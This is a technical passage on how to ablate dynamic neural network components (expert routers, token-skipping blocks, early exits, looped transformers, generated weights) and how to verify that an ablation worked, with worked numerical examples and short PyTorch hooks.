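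The labels in *The Expert Strikes Back* may still be correct but incomplete. Herbst and colleagues based them on the passages where each expert contributed most, so a label can describe an expert's strongest use and miss its other uses. The RouterInterp results are better evidence about the full range of inputs for which an expert is selected, because the method looks for many separate reasons for selecting it.

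An ablation tested only on code could therefore make the expert for C and spices look like a programming specialist. Mean ablation can also mislead, because the mean may be typical of neither use. If the expert outputs 10 for C directives and −10 for spices, and both are equally common, its mean output is 0, so mean ablation is identical to zeroing. An experimenter could compute a separate mean for each kind of input, but the replacement would still show which kind the expert had received.

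## How can layers be ablated when they are skipped, repeated or generated?

A mixture-of-experts router chooses which experts process a token, but every token still goes through the layer once. Other networks let a token skip a layer, send it through the same layer many times, or compute the layer's weights from the input. In these networks, "ablating layer 5" can mean several different experiments, some with odd results. For example, in a simple loop with a halting test, removing one pass can leave the output unchanged.

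### Layers that only some tokens use

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, built language models in which some blocks process only a fixed number of tokens, *k*. A small router gives each token *i* a weight *rᵢ*, and the block updates the *k* tokens with the highest weights:

new *xᵢ* = *xᵢ* + *rᵢ f*(selected tokens) if token *i* is selected, and *xᵢ* otherwise.

Here *f* is the block's attention and MLP. In the best version, every other block works this way and processes 256 of 2,048 tokens, or 12.5%. The remaining tokens pass through the block unchanged, and the selected tokens can't attend to them there.

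Suppose four tokens have router weights of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and the block takes two of them. An experimenter could ablate the block for all tokens or only for token 1:

| Operation | Tokens the block updates | Can they attend to token 1 there? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 2 | Yes |
| Zero the block's output | None | – |
| Zero its output for token 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Mask token 1's router weight | 2 and 3 | No |

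Masking lets token 3 into the block, so the result reflects both the loss of one update and the gain of another. Because the selection compares all the tokens in a text, an ablation that changes a late token's weight can also change whether the block processes an earlier one.

During generation, the model can't select tokens by comparing them with later ones, because the later tokens don't exist yet. Raposo and colleagues therefore train the model to predict from each token alone whether it would be selected, which it does with about 99% accuracy. An experimenter who ablates a block while scoring finished text may thus see slightly different routes from those the model takes when it generates text.

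When only some tokens use a block, the measured effect of ablating it depends on which tokens are averaged over. If ablation raises the loss by 0.5 on the 10% of tokens that use the block and doesn't change it on the rest, the average increase is 0.5 over the tokens that use the block and 0.05 over all tokens. The first average measures how much the block matters for the tokens it processes, and the second measures how much it matters for the model's overall performance.

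Tokens that did not use the block may also be affected, because they can attend to the changed tokens in later layers. If each of them loses 0.02 this way, the average rises to 0.068, and they account for about a quarter of it. The effect on each group is therefore worth reporting as well as the average.

The 0.5 also applies only to tokens that the router selected. The experimenter has to force the other tokens through the block to find out whether it would help them.

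The share of tokens that use a layer depends on the text. In the small models of *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026), the routers skipped less on Wikipedia text than on Shakespeare, and were more likely to skip punctuation and spaces than characters in the middle of words. *LayerRoute* (2026) confirms that the input affects which layers its router skips, but its search for the signal behind those choices was inconclusive.

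**A source's average routing weight can be a poor guide to its importance.** *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) tests a model in which each attention layer and MLP takes a weighted mixture of earlier outputs as its input. The model skips nothing, but the weights vary with the input, much like a router's. In the MLPs, the current block's output received the largest share of the weight, 0.603, and removing it lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.25. The original token embedding received less than half as much weight, yet removing it lowered the log-probability by 6.38.

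Raposo and colleagues also trained a model with a random router in place of the learned one. It did much worse than an ordinary transformer, while models with the learned router matched or beat the ordinary transformer for the same training compute. The comparison shows that the choice of tokens matters, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing a block from a trained model.

### When an ablation moves the exit

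In an early-exit network, ablating a layer beyond the point where an input exits has no effect on the output for that input. Ablating a layer before that point can change whether a classifier's confidence reaches the threshold, and therefore how many layers run.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.92 after block 3, so it stops there. With block 2 ablated, the probability after block 3 is 0.80, so the network continues to block 4, where the probability reaches 0.93 and it stops.

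| Run | Blocks run | Probability of the right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Block 2 ablated, exit held at block 3 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Block 2 ablated, exit free to move | 4 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

The ablation appears to improve the network slightly when the exit can move, but it raises the loss by 0.14 when the exit is fixed. When the exit could move, the network made up for the missing block by running another one. The loss doesn't measure that computation, so the experimenter should also report the number of blocks run. The network can also run fewer layers if a replacement value makes an early classifier confidently wrong, because it then skips layers that might have corrected the error.

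Experimenters sometimes force an early exit in an ordinary model by cutting off its last layers. The output layer then receives values unlike those it was trained on. Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, measured part of this damage in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model with 28 layers. The full model's confidence best matched its accuracy when all the output scores were divided by 1.03. With only four layers left, the best divisor was 1.91, which means the shortened model was overconfident. This overconfidence accounted for 16.5% of the rise in loss, so at least that much of the effect did not come from losing the removed layers' computation.

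### One layer, many passes

A looped or depth-recurrent transformer runs the same layers several times for each token. The best-known recent example is Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has two opening layers, four core layers that repeat, and two closing layers. The opening layers turn the prompt into an embedding *e*. Each pass through the core, *R*, then updates a state *s* that starts as random noise:

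*sᵢ* = *R*(*e*, *sᵢ₋₁*).

After the last pass, the closing layers turn the state into a prediction. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of passes during training, so users can choose how many to run. With 32 passes, the eight stored layers unfold into 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, call each execution of a layer a virtual layer. In Huginn, "the layer" could therefore mean any of these:

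| Target | Number, with 32 passes | How to ablate it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored core layer | 4 | Change its weights, which affects all 32 passes |
| Virtual core layer | 128 | Use a hook that counts calls |
| Whole pass | 32 | Return the state unchanged |
| Prompt embedding *e*, as one pass reads it | 32 | Scale or replace *e* in that pass |

This hook counts calls and zeroes only the second pass through `step` in the toy model's repeated block:

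```python
def zero_on_pass(n):
    count = 0
    def hook(module, args, output):
        nonlocal count
        count += 1
        return torch.zeros_like(output) if count == n else output
    return hook

handle = model.blocks[2].step.register_forward_hook(zero_on_pass(2))
y = model(x)
handle.remove()
```

The pass numbers TorchLens assigns can help the experimenter choose `n`. Every run needs a new counter, including the run for each token a language model generates. Otherwise, the ablation affects only the first run.

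**Skipping a whole pass.** If the number of passes is fixed and every pass does the same calculation, skipping any one of them has the same effect. Skipping pass 3 of 32 leaves 31 identical updates, and so does skipping pass 30. This applies to Huginn if it starts from the same random state and all tokens skip the pass together. Geiping and colleagues tried giving the core the current pass number, but left this out because the resulting models couldn't run for more passes than in training.

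Skipping a pass in such a model therefore can't show what that particular pass does. The experimenter has to ablate something smaller, such as one layer or one piece of information during that pass.

### When the halting test reacts

The toy model runs until a test on *x* succeeds. Suppose it normally needs three passes, which produce *x₁*, *x₂* and *x₃*. The hook above makes the second pass add nothing:

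| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | *x₁* | *x₂* | *x₃*, stop | – |
| Second pass zeroed | *x₁* | *x₁* | *x₂* | *x₃*, stop |

The halting test runs on *x₁* again and fails again, so the loop continues. The third pass then makes the update that the second would have made. The ablation only adds a fourth pass and leaves the output unchanged, so its measured effect is zero even though the output depends on every one of those updates.

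Zeroing `step` on every pass is worse because the value never changes, so the loop either stops after its first pass or runs forever. A cap on the number of passes would prevent the endless loop, but it would also change the previous result. A cap of three, for example, would stop the model at *x₂*.

Huginn responds in the opposite way. Geiping and colleagues show that users can stop its loop without a trained halting test, when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions after two successive passes falls below 0.0005. If the experimenter skips a pass, the two predictions are identical, so the model stops at once. An experimenter who meant to remove only pass 5 would also remove every pass after it.

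In a language model, changing the number of passes for one token can affect later tokens. Attention on a given pass normally reads what earlier tokens stored on the same pass. If an earlier token stopped before that pass, Huginn reads that token's most recent entry instead. For example, if an ablation makes a token stop after 10 passes instead of 20, later tokens read its pass-10 entry on pass 11 and every pass after that.

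As with routers, the experimenter can keep the number of passes fixed by replaying the intact run's halting decisions. None of the experiments described below ablates part of a looped model while a halting test can change the number of passes, so none measures how much of an ablation's effect comes from such changes.

### Removing information from one pass

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compares ablating on one pass through the layers with ablating on several. One of its models is Ouro-2.6B, which sends each token through 48 layers four times. The experiments remove an activation direction that represents a concept needed for the answer. That concept would be Italy in a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot.

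| Ablation in Ouro-2.6B | Correct answers that stayed correct |
|---|---|
| Concept's direction, on passes 2 to 4 | 71% |
| Concept's direction, on pass 2 only | 100% (42 of 42) |
| An unrelated word's direction | 100% |
| Ten main directions in the activations, on pass 2 only | 14% (6 of 42) |

The paper's explanation for the second row is that later passes work the concept out again, so the result may not mean that pass 2 doesn't need it. In a related test, the experimenters swapped in a different concept on pass 2 alone. In the trials where this failed to change the final answer, the answer matching the new concept had reached a median rank of 7 among possible next tokens by the end of pass 2. By the end of pass 4 it had dropped to 44, and the original answer was back in first place.

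This is a form of self-repair, though here the ablated layers themselves repair the damage on a later pass. The last row shows its limits. Removing ten random directions left 87–97% of the answers intact across the three models tested, so the number of directions removed does not by itself explain the damage in that row. An experimenter who removed only the single direction would have greatly underestimated what pass 2 contributes.

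**The prompt as a second input.** Huginn reads the prompt embedding on every pass, while Ouro reads it only at the start, which affects how long an ablation lasts. Reducing the embedding to a quarter of its strength or less changed the next token for all eight prompts tested, even when the reduction covered only the last four of 16 passes. At three quarters of its strength, the next token stayed the same for seven or eight of the prompts. Replacing the embedding with that of a different prompt changed the answer to the new prompt's in all 30 tests, even when the swap came as late as pass 12.

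Huginn's state therefore retains much less information by itself than its constant content suggests. Information that seems to persist for 16 passes is mostly recomputed from the prompt, so the effect of ablating the state early can fade.

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) saw the same contrast when they added random noise to the starting state of eight looped models. The models that read the prompt once produced broken or unrelated text when the noise was four times as large as the state, while those that reread it were largely unaffected by noise 50 times as large.

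In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) ablated each use of an attention head separately. Their looped model has 28 stored layers and runs the middle eight twice, so they treated it as having 36 layers of heads. They replaced between 1% and 20% of the heads with their mean outputs. At the larger fractions, removing induction heads, which attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, did more damage in the looped model than in an ordinary one. The strongest induction heads tended to appear on both passes. Zeroing a looped head's weights would have removed both uses, so ablating the same percentage of stored heads could remove more uses in the looped part.

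### What a pass does varies

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models to follow arrows from node to node around a shuffled cycle. In one test, the model had eight passes to take six steps. They replaced its state after a chosen pass with the state from a run that had started at another node. In two of three trained models, replacing the state after pass 2 was enough to make every answer follow the other run. In the third, this took until pass 6. The three models differed only in their random seed, so a finding about pass 2 may not apply to another model trained from the same design.

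The work done in each pass can also differ between inputs to the same model. On a similar task in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), one path advanced by about one node per pass and another by about two. Cutting a pass from that model could remove one step on some inputs and two on others.

### Cutting passes off the end

The simplest ablation of a looped model is to run fewer passes, but the result depends heavily on the metric. In six of the eight models that Olszowiec and colleagues studied, 76–89% of the generated tokens were already the model's top choice after the first pass and remained so in later passes. Judged by the top choice alone, those later passes would seem to have almost no effect. A metric based on probabilities could show a clear effect, because 73–88% of the total change in the predicted probabilities in the same models came after the top choice had settled.

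Extra passes can also lower accuracy. Ouro-1.4B was trained with four passes. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran it with six, its accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt fell from 0.605 to 0.580. Ablating the last two of those six passes would therefore raise accuracy.

An ablation may have little effect just because the model's state has stopped changing. Blayney and colleagues found that three of four looped models settle into a cycle in which each layer produces nearly the same output on every pass. Skipping a pass then changes almost nothing, though the layers are still needed to reach that cycle. Dau and colleagues found that halving Huginn's passes from 32 to 16 raised its loss by less than 0.002. When Geiping and colleagues stopped the passes for each token as soon as its predictions settled, the average score on a conversation benchmark fell only from 5.63 to 5.56.

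Dau and colleagues also tried to separate what is lost when passes are cut. Their own model has two different blocks and normally runs each of them four times. They compared four schedules:

| Schedule | Loss |
|---|---|
| First block once | 2.64 |
| First block eight times, each marked as pass 1 | 1.96 |
| First block eight times, marked as passes 1 to 4 and then repeating 4 | 2.00 |
| Both blocks, four times each | 1.22 |

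From the first two rows they conclude that nearly half of the apparent benefit of depth "is not depth", since the second schedule adds no new kind of computation. That conclusion depends on how depth is defined. All the passes in the middle two rows use the same weights, so those schedules should differ only in the pass number that the block receives. Their losses are similar, which shows that this number hardly matters. The extra passes themselves still help, since running the block eight times instead of once lowered the loss by 0.68.

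A better-supported result concerns the output layer. This model had always trained with eight passes, and its confidence was badly off at any other number. Dau and colleagues trained it for 1,000 more steps with a varying number of passes, which reduced the share of the loss gap due to misplaced confidence from 29.9% to 5.1%. The same amount of extra training at a fixed eight passes left it at 27.3%. Cutting passes is therefore a cleaner ablation in models trained with varying numbers of passes, such as Huginn. Dau and colleagues warn that their method of splitting the gap doesn't apply to models with halting gates.

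### Weights that the network computes

A hypernetwork is a network that generates weights for another network. Some recent systems use one to turn a task description or a document into a LoRA adapter, which works like an ordinary adapter until the one generated from the next input replaces it.

Other models change their weights while reading. A layer with fast weights keeps a matrix *W* and updates it at each token *t*, for example by

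*Wₜ* = *Wₜ₋₁* + *vₜkₜ*ᵀ,

where *vₜ* and *kₜ* are vectors computed from the token. In test-time training, the update is a step of gradient descent on a small task that the model sets up from its input, such as reconstructing part of it.

When a generator produces a layer's weights, "the layer" can mean the generator, the weights it produced for one input, or the place in the network where those weights act. Suppose a generator turns an input *c* into a weight *w* = 1 + 2*c*, and the network outputs *wx* + *c*, so *c* also reaches the output directly. With *c* = 3 and *x* = 2, the weight is 7 and the output is 17.

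| What the experimenter ablates | Weight | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 17 | – |
| The generator's trained factor, 2, set to zero | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| The generated weight, set to zero | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| The generated weight, set to its mean over *c* = 1 and *c* = 3 | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| The input *c*, set to zero | 1 | 2 | 15 |

Zeroing the generator's factor leaves a default weight of 1 for every input, which tests whether the network needs weights tailored to the input. Zeroing the generated weight removes the layer's whole contribution for this input. Zeroing *c* removes both the tailoring and the direct route, so it can't show how much the generated weight contributed. With a generated adapter, removing the document causes the same problem if the document is also in the prompt.

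To mean-ablate a generated LoRA adapter, the experimenter should average the product *BA* or the adapter's outputs, not *A* and *B* separately, because different pairs of matrices can give the same product. Suppose a generator produces *A* = 1 and *B* = 1 for one document and *A* = −1 and *B* = −1 for another. Both adapters multiply their input by 1, and so does the average of their products. But the separate means of *A* and *B* are both 0, so using them would remove the adapter entirely.

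Under the fast-weight rule above, token *s* contributes exactly *vₛkₛ*ᵀ to *W*, so the experimenter can remove that update by subtracting it, without changing the rest of the sum. The subtraction may still affect later layers and later tokens.

Under test-time training, each update depends on the ones before it. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and each update moves it halfway to 4. Two updates take it to 2 and then to 3. If the experimenter skips the first, the second takes it from 0 to 2. The skipped update had added 2, but the final weight is only 1 lower, because the second update now adds 2 instead of 1. If the experimenter instead replays the second update at its recorded size of 1, the final weight is 1, which is lower by the full 2.

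The experimenter also has to check when the program resets such weights. If they carry over from one input to the next, an ablated run can change the intact run that follows it.

### Is attention a generated layer?

Attention fits this description in one sense. A head's query and key matrices generate its attention pattern, a matrix that exists only during the run, like the weights from a hypernetwork.

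The three ablations also apply to an attention head. If the experimenter zeroes the query matrix and there are no constant terms, every score becomes 0, so the head attends equally to the available tokens and still produces an output, the average of their values. Replacing the attention pattern for one input tests whether that pattern mattered. Changing the tokens alters both the pattern and the values it mixes.

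An experimenter can also remove a head while keeping the other heads' generated attention patterns fixed, as researchers do to measure direct effects. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) compares this method with simply zeroing the head. The results were similar, which suggests that changes in later attention patterns contributed little to the measured effects.

The comparison is limited because the generated matrices do different things. An attention pattern sets how much each token contributes, while the matrices that transform each token's values are learned in training and then stay fixed. A hypernetwork or fast-weight layer generates the matrix that does the transforming.

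The softmax is the other difference. Without it, a head's output for a query *q* would be

Σ *vⱼ*(*kⱼ* · *q*) = (Σ *vⱼkⱼ*ᵀ)*q*,

and the sum in brackets is exactly the fast-weight matrix. This is how some forms of linear attention work. In such a head, the experimenter can remove one token's contribution and leave the others as they were. In ordinary attention, the softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so removing a token raises all the rest. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first changes the others to 0.6 and 0.4, just as dropping an expert and renormalizing strengthens the experts that remain.

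## How can an experimenter check that an ablation hit its target?

An ablation that misses its target usually still produces a plausible number. A hook may never fire, the model may not use the edited value, or the test inputs may never reach the component. An experimenter can catch most of these failures before interpreting the result. The first check is a run that alters nothing.

### Run the tools without an ablation

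The experimenter attaches everything the ablation needs but writes each value back unchanged, then removes the tools and runs the model again:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    plain = model(x)
    handle = target.register_forward_hook(lambda module, args, output: output)
    same = model(x)
    handle.remove()
    after = model(x)

print((plain - same).abs().max(), (plain - after).abs().max())
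```

If the first number isn't zero, the tools themselves change the output, perhaps because a wrapper computes something differently or a hook makes the library choose another routine. The second number shows whether the tools still affect the output after they are removed.

Replaying routing decisions needs the same control. Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, wanted to make one version of OLMoE use the experts that another version had selected. They first replayed the model's own recorded choices. The loss was 2.276696 with and without the replay, so the replay code added no error.

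A library that reimplements or rearranges a model can't always match the original's outputs exactly. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test of Mixtral in half precision (16 bits per number). The differences between its logits and the original model's had a standard deviation of about 0.002, which was higher than normal because small errors sometimes changed which expert the router selected. *Special Cases* recommends keeping the original weights or using a more precise number format.

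In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) set tolerances before ablating any experts. Their average loss had to match Hugging Face's to within 0.01 in half precision and 0.0001 in full precision. After they removed an ablation, the loss had to return to within 0.001 of its starting value.

The 0.01 tolerance is loose for this purpose, because in the same study, removing the highest-weighted expert from OLMoE's first layer raised the loss by only 0.009 on average. A constant error would cancel when the experimenter subtracts one instrumented run's loss from another's, but an error that changes the routing might not.

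### How much do results vary without an ablation?

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different GPU routines add numbers in different orders, and the routine a library uses may depend on the hardware, the number format or the batch size (the number of inputs processed together).

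A tiny input error can make a router choose a different expert, whereas in most layers it causes a tiny output error. Suppose the lowest-scoring selected expert scores 0.504 and the best unselected one scores 0.500. If each score can shift by 0.003, they could become 0.501 and 0.503, and the second expert would replace the first. If no score shifts by more than ε, the selection stays the same whenever the gap between these two scores exceeds 2ε.

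Small gaps are common. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measured the gaps in raw router scores in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The median was between 0.047 and 0.078, and 62–79% of decisions had a gap below 0.1.

Changing the software can change which experts a router selects, even when the weights and the text stay the same. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same text through Qwen3-30B-A3B in two engines, one for generating text and one for training. About 10% of the routers selected different experts, and for 94% of tokens the selection differed in at least one layer.

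Sakthivel and colleagues compressed OLMoE's weights to lower precision, which causes larger errors than a change of routine. Each layer selects eight experts per token. On average, 0.22 of those eight changed with 8-bit weights and 0.53 changed with 4-bit weights. Most of the changes involved the experts ranked eighth and ninth.

Changing the batch can change a model's output. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared running each prompt alone with running it in a batch of 50 on the same GPU. The largest logit change averaged 0.28, and the model's top next-token choice changed on 1.0% of prompts. The source code may not reveal whether a change of batch matters. According to *Detent* (2026), 18 settings of the expert routine in Qwen3-30B-A3B gave bit-identical results, but only measurement can show which routines agree.

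Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the attention routine inside one engine, and the generated text changed on 39–55% of prompts. Small errors can change the chosen token directly, without changing the routing, so an experimenter has to record the selected experts to find out whether the routing changed.

These changes in routing may matter little for an average loss but a lot for a claim about one token. When Sakthivel and colleagues made full-precision OLMoE follow the 4-bit model's choices of expert, the loss rose by only 0.0023, which was 2.7% of the increase that the 4-bit weights caused. Ma and colleagues compared the probabilities that two engines gave to individual tokens. Replaying the first engine's choices of expert in the second halved the average divergence between them and made large disagreements about ten times rarer.

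### Setting the noise level

The experimenter can measure noise by repeating the intact run with changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different batch size or routine. If the average loss varies by up to 0.003 across these runs, an ablation effect of 0.002 could be noise, but an effect of 0.05 is too large to be explained that way. The experimenter has to measure noise with the same metric and number of inputs as the ablation, because averaging over more inputs usually reduces noise.

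Running the intact and ablated models with the same settings and batches removes much of this variation. But any ablation slightly alters later values, so it can change near-tied routing decisions even if the component contributes nothing useful. To estimate this effect, the experimenter can change one weight by the smallest step the number format allows and see how much the metric moves. The change has to survive rounding, and *MoE Pretraining* (Xin, 2026) found that on a GPU it often disappeared when the program converted the weight to half precision.

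Tokens from the same prompt are not independent, so treating each one as a separate observation makes the results look too certain. Sakthivel and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts.

When an ablation study retrains the model, numerical noise can grow during training. Xin trained small mixture-of-experts models with the same starting weights and data but divided the work between processors in different ways. By the end of training, 92% of routing decisions differed between runs, and the predictions differed about 80% as much as they did with a new random seed. In the first 16 training steps, nearly all the changed decisions were near-ties. These made up 2.7% of decisions with 8 experts and 23.3% with 64.

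The final losses ranged only from 4.576 to 4.610, almost entirely within the range of 4.582 to 4.626 for new seeds. Experimenters can therefore still compare losses in an ablation study if the effect clearly exceeds the variation between seeds, but they can't assume that expert 2 does the same job in two training runs. Xin's models had at most 117 million parameters and were trained briefly, so the exact figures may not apply to large models.

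### Did the intervention fire?

If each expert is a separate module, the experimenter can count how many times the hook on that module runs. If the library packs the experts together, the hook runs whenever the layer does, even if no token was routed to expert 2. The experimenter then has to count the edited selections instead, for example by adding `int((chosen == 2).sum())` to a counter each time the earlier `zero_expert_2` hook runs.

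The hook's token count should equal the number of times the router selected expert 2 in the same run. The experimenter can also check the total number of tokens. Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens and the model generates 20 more, storing its earlier results so that it processes each token only once. A hook on a layer that every token uses should run on 69 tokens, because the model stops before processing the last one it generates. A count of 50 would mean the hook stopped working after the prompt.

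For an ablation that edits weights, the equivalent check is to compare the weights before and after. Sakthivel and colleagues found that their compression tool missed the experts when used with Transformers 5, because it looked for ordinary linear layers and the library had packed the experts into shared tensors. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the tool reported replacing no linear layers. Their program now stops with an error if any expert's weights are unchanged after compression.

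A hook can fire without affecting the output, for example if it edits a copy that the model never reads. A small ablation effect doesn't show whether this has happened, since a working ablation may also have little effect if the component is redundant or later layers compensate. To check, the experimenter can replace the component's output with random values 1,000 times its normal size. If the model's final output doesn't change at all, the edit probably isn't reaching the rest of the model.

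An experimenter can also check that the change doesn't affect anything it shouldn't. In a language model that reads from left to right, altering token 10 should leave the predictions at tokens 1 to 9 unchanged, apart from numerical noise. If they change, the attention mask may be missing. This test doesn't work if tokens compete for places in a layer.

Engmann and colleagues checked that ablating an expert had a larger effect at a position where the router had selected it than at a position where the router had not. If the hook removes only that expert's output at that position, ablating an expert the router did not select should have no effect. If it does have an effect, that suggests the hook is editing another expert or another token.

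### Were the recorded values correct?

Mean and resample ablation write in values recorded from earlier runs. A recording can have the right shape but the wrong numbers, which Taylor and Kriegeskorte call a silent error. TorchLens has a built-in test for this that works backwards from the model's true output:

1. Take the last operation and run it again on the saved values of its inputs.
2. Compare the result with the true output.
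3. If they match, repeat the test on the operations that produced those inputs, and continue back to the start of the model.

Suppose a model multiplies its input by −2, applies ReLU and adds 3. For an input of 1, the values are −2, 0 and 3. If TorchLens had saved −5 instead of −2, the addition would pass the test, and so would ReLU, which turns both −5 and −2 into 0. The multiplication would fail, because 1 × −2 is not −5.

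TorchLens also replaces each operation's inputs with random values and checks that the result changes. Without this check, a match would be weak evidence that the saved inputs were right. The test makes exceptions for cases such as multiplication by zero, where changing the input doesn't change the result.

Taylor and Kriegeskorte ran the test on more than 700 image models from the TIMM library, and on video, audio and language models. The test works only if TorchLens has saved every intermediate value. The current package also includes a compatibility report that, according to TorchLens, inspects the model without running it. The report can find unsupported features, but confirming the saved values requires running the model.

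An experimenter can check an ablation in the same way, by changing one saved value, recomputing the recorded operations that follow it and comparing the result with the hooked model's output. The recomputation keeps the original sequence of operations, so if the two outputs differ, either the hook is wrong or the ablation changed that sequence in the hooked model. Recording the new routing decisions can show which.

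### Did the test inputs reach the component?

If a component processes a share *p* of tokens and the tokens are independent, the probability that none of *n* tokens reaches it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an expert that processes 0.1% of tokens:

| Tokens in the test | Probability that none reaches the expert | Expected number that do |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 10 |
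| 100,000 | Practically zero | 100 |

A test on 1,000 tokens would probably miss about 7 of 20 such experts, and one token is not enough to estimate an expert's average effect. In mean ablation, if no reference token reaches an expert, there is no mean to use, and code that substitutes zero would perform a zero ablation without warning.

Real tokens are not independent, and the kind of text matters as much as the amount. *AgentReplay* (2026) compared test requests that matched real ones only in length with requests that reproduced the actual tokens. In a model with 256 experts per layer, the 32 experts selected most often in the length-matched requests received 77.7% of the prompt's expert selections. With the actual tokens, the same experts received 13.8%, close to the 12.5% they would get if all experts were selected equally often.

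Some experts are active mainly at one point in a response. *RTAQ* (2026) identified a group of experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B associated with the end of the model's reasoning. The router selected about 83% of the group at that point, compared with 5–7% at positions during the reasoning. A test that cuts responses short would miss the point where these experts matter most.

### Finding the relevant parts with dynamic slicing

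Coverage shows which components ran, but not which ones influenced the output. Program slicing, which Mark Weiser introduced in 1981, traces this influence in ordinary software. A static slice contains every statement that could affect a chosen value for any input, while a dynamic slice contains only the statements that affected it in a particular run.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the method to image networks. Almost every neuron in such a network affects the output a little, so their tool, NNSlicer, looks for the neurons that contribute most. It works in three phases:

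1. It runs the training data and records each neuron's average activation.
2. It runs the inputs of interest and records how far each neuron departs from its average.
3. It starts at the chosen output and works backwards, estimating how much each earlier neuron contributed.

For a neuron that computes a weighted sum, the contribution of input *i* is

*C* · Δ*y* · *wᵢ*Δ*xᵢ*,

where *C* is the neuron's own contribution to the chosen output, Δ*y* and Δ*xᵢ* are the departures from average of the neuron and its input, and *wᵢ* is the weight between them. Suppose *C* is 1 and the neuron has two inputs, with weights of 2 and −1, that are 2 and 1 above average. The neuron is then 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3 above average. The contributions are 1 × 3 × 4 = 12 and 1 × 3 × (−1) = −3. NNSlicer drops the smallest contributions and keeps only the signs of the rest, so that operations with different scales count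 equally.

Zhang, Li and colleagues used the slices to detect images that an attacker had altered to fool a network. Across 17 kinds of attack, the detector caught all the altered images, and on average 83% of the images it flagged had been altered. They also built smaller networks from the slices for selected image classes. These networks could exceed 80% accuracy without further training, which is more direct evidence that the slices contained the parts needed to recognize those classes.

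NNSlicer is slow. Slicing one image took about 39 seconds on a small network, ResNet10, and 553 seconds on ResNet18. Processing images in batches reduced this to 3.4 and 45.2 seconds per image. NNSlicer also supports only the operations common in convolutional networks.

A slice can suggest what to ablate, but the contributions it assigns to components are estimates from runs of the intact model. Engmann and colleagues tested four statistics from such runs, including how often the router selects an expert and how large the expert's output is, at five layers in each of three models. None reliably predicted which active expert's removal would raise the loss more at a given token. This is a good reason to confirm a slice by ablation, though it doesn't refute slicing, because the statistics are averages over many inputs and a slice is specific to the inputs of interest.

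### What to report

Papers often don't name the engine, the software that ran the model. Verma cites a 2026 survey of 9,018 machine learning papers that ran language models locally. Among those that released no code, only about 36% named the engine. In the same survey, one model's accuracy on school mathematics varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines, with the same weights and prompts.

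For an ablation of a dynamic component, readers need at least the following:

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Software and hardware | Library versions, the model's commit hash, GPU, number format and batch size |
| Routines | The attention and expert routines that actually ran, and whether the model was compiled |
| Target | The component's name, and the tokens or passes affected |
| Replacement value | The value or formula, and for a mean, which inputs it covers |
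| Path | Free or fixed, which decisions were fixed, and how many changed if they were free |
| Firing counts | Edited tokens out of all tokens, and the number of prompts they came from |
| Noise level | The variation between intact runs, in the same metric as the effect |

Sakthivel and colleagues also published the experts selected for each token, so other researchers can recalculate the routing results without a GPU.
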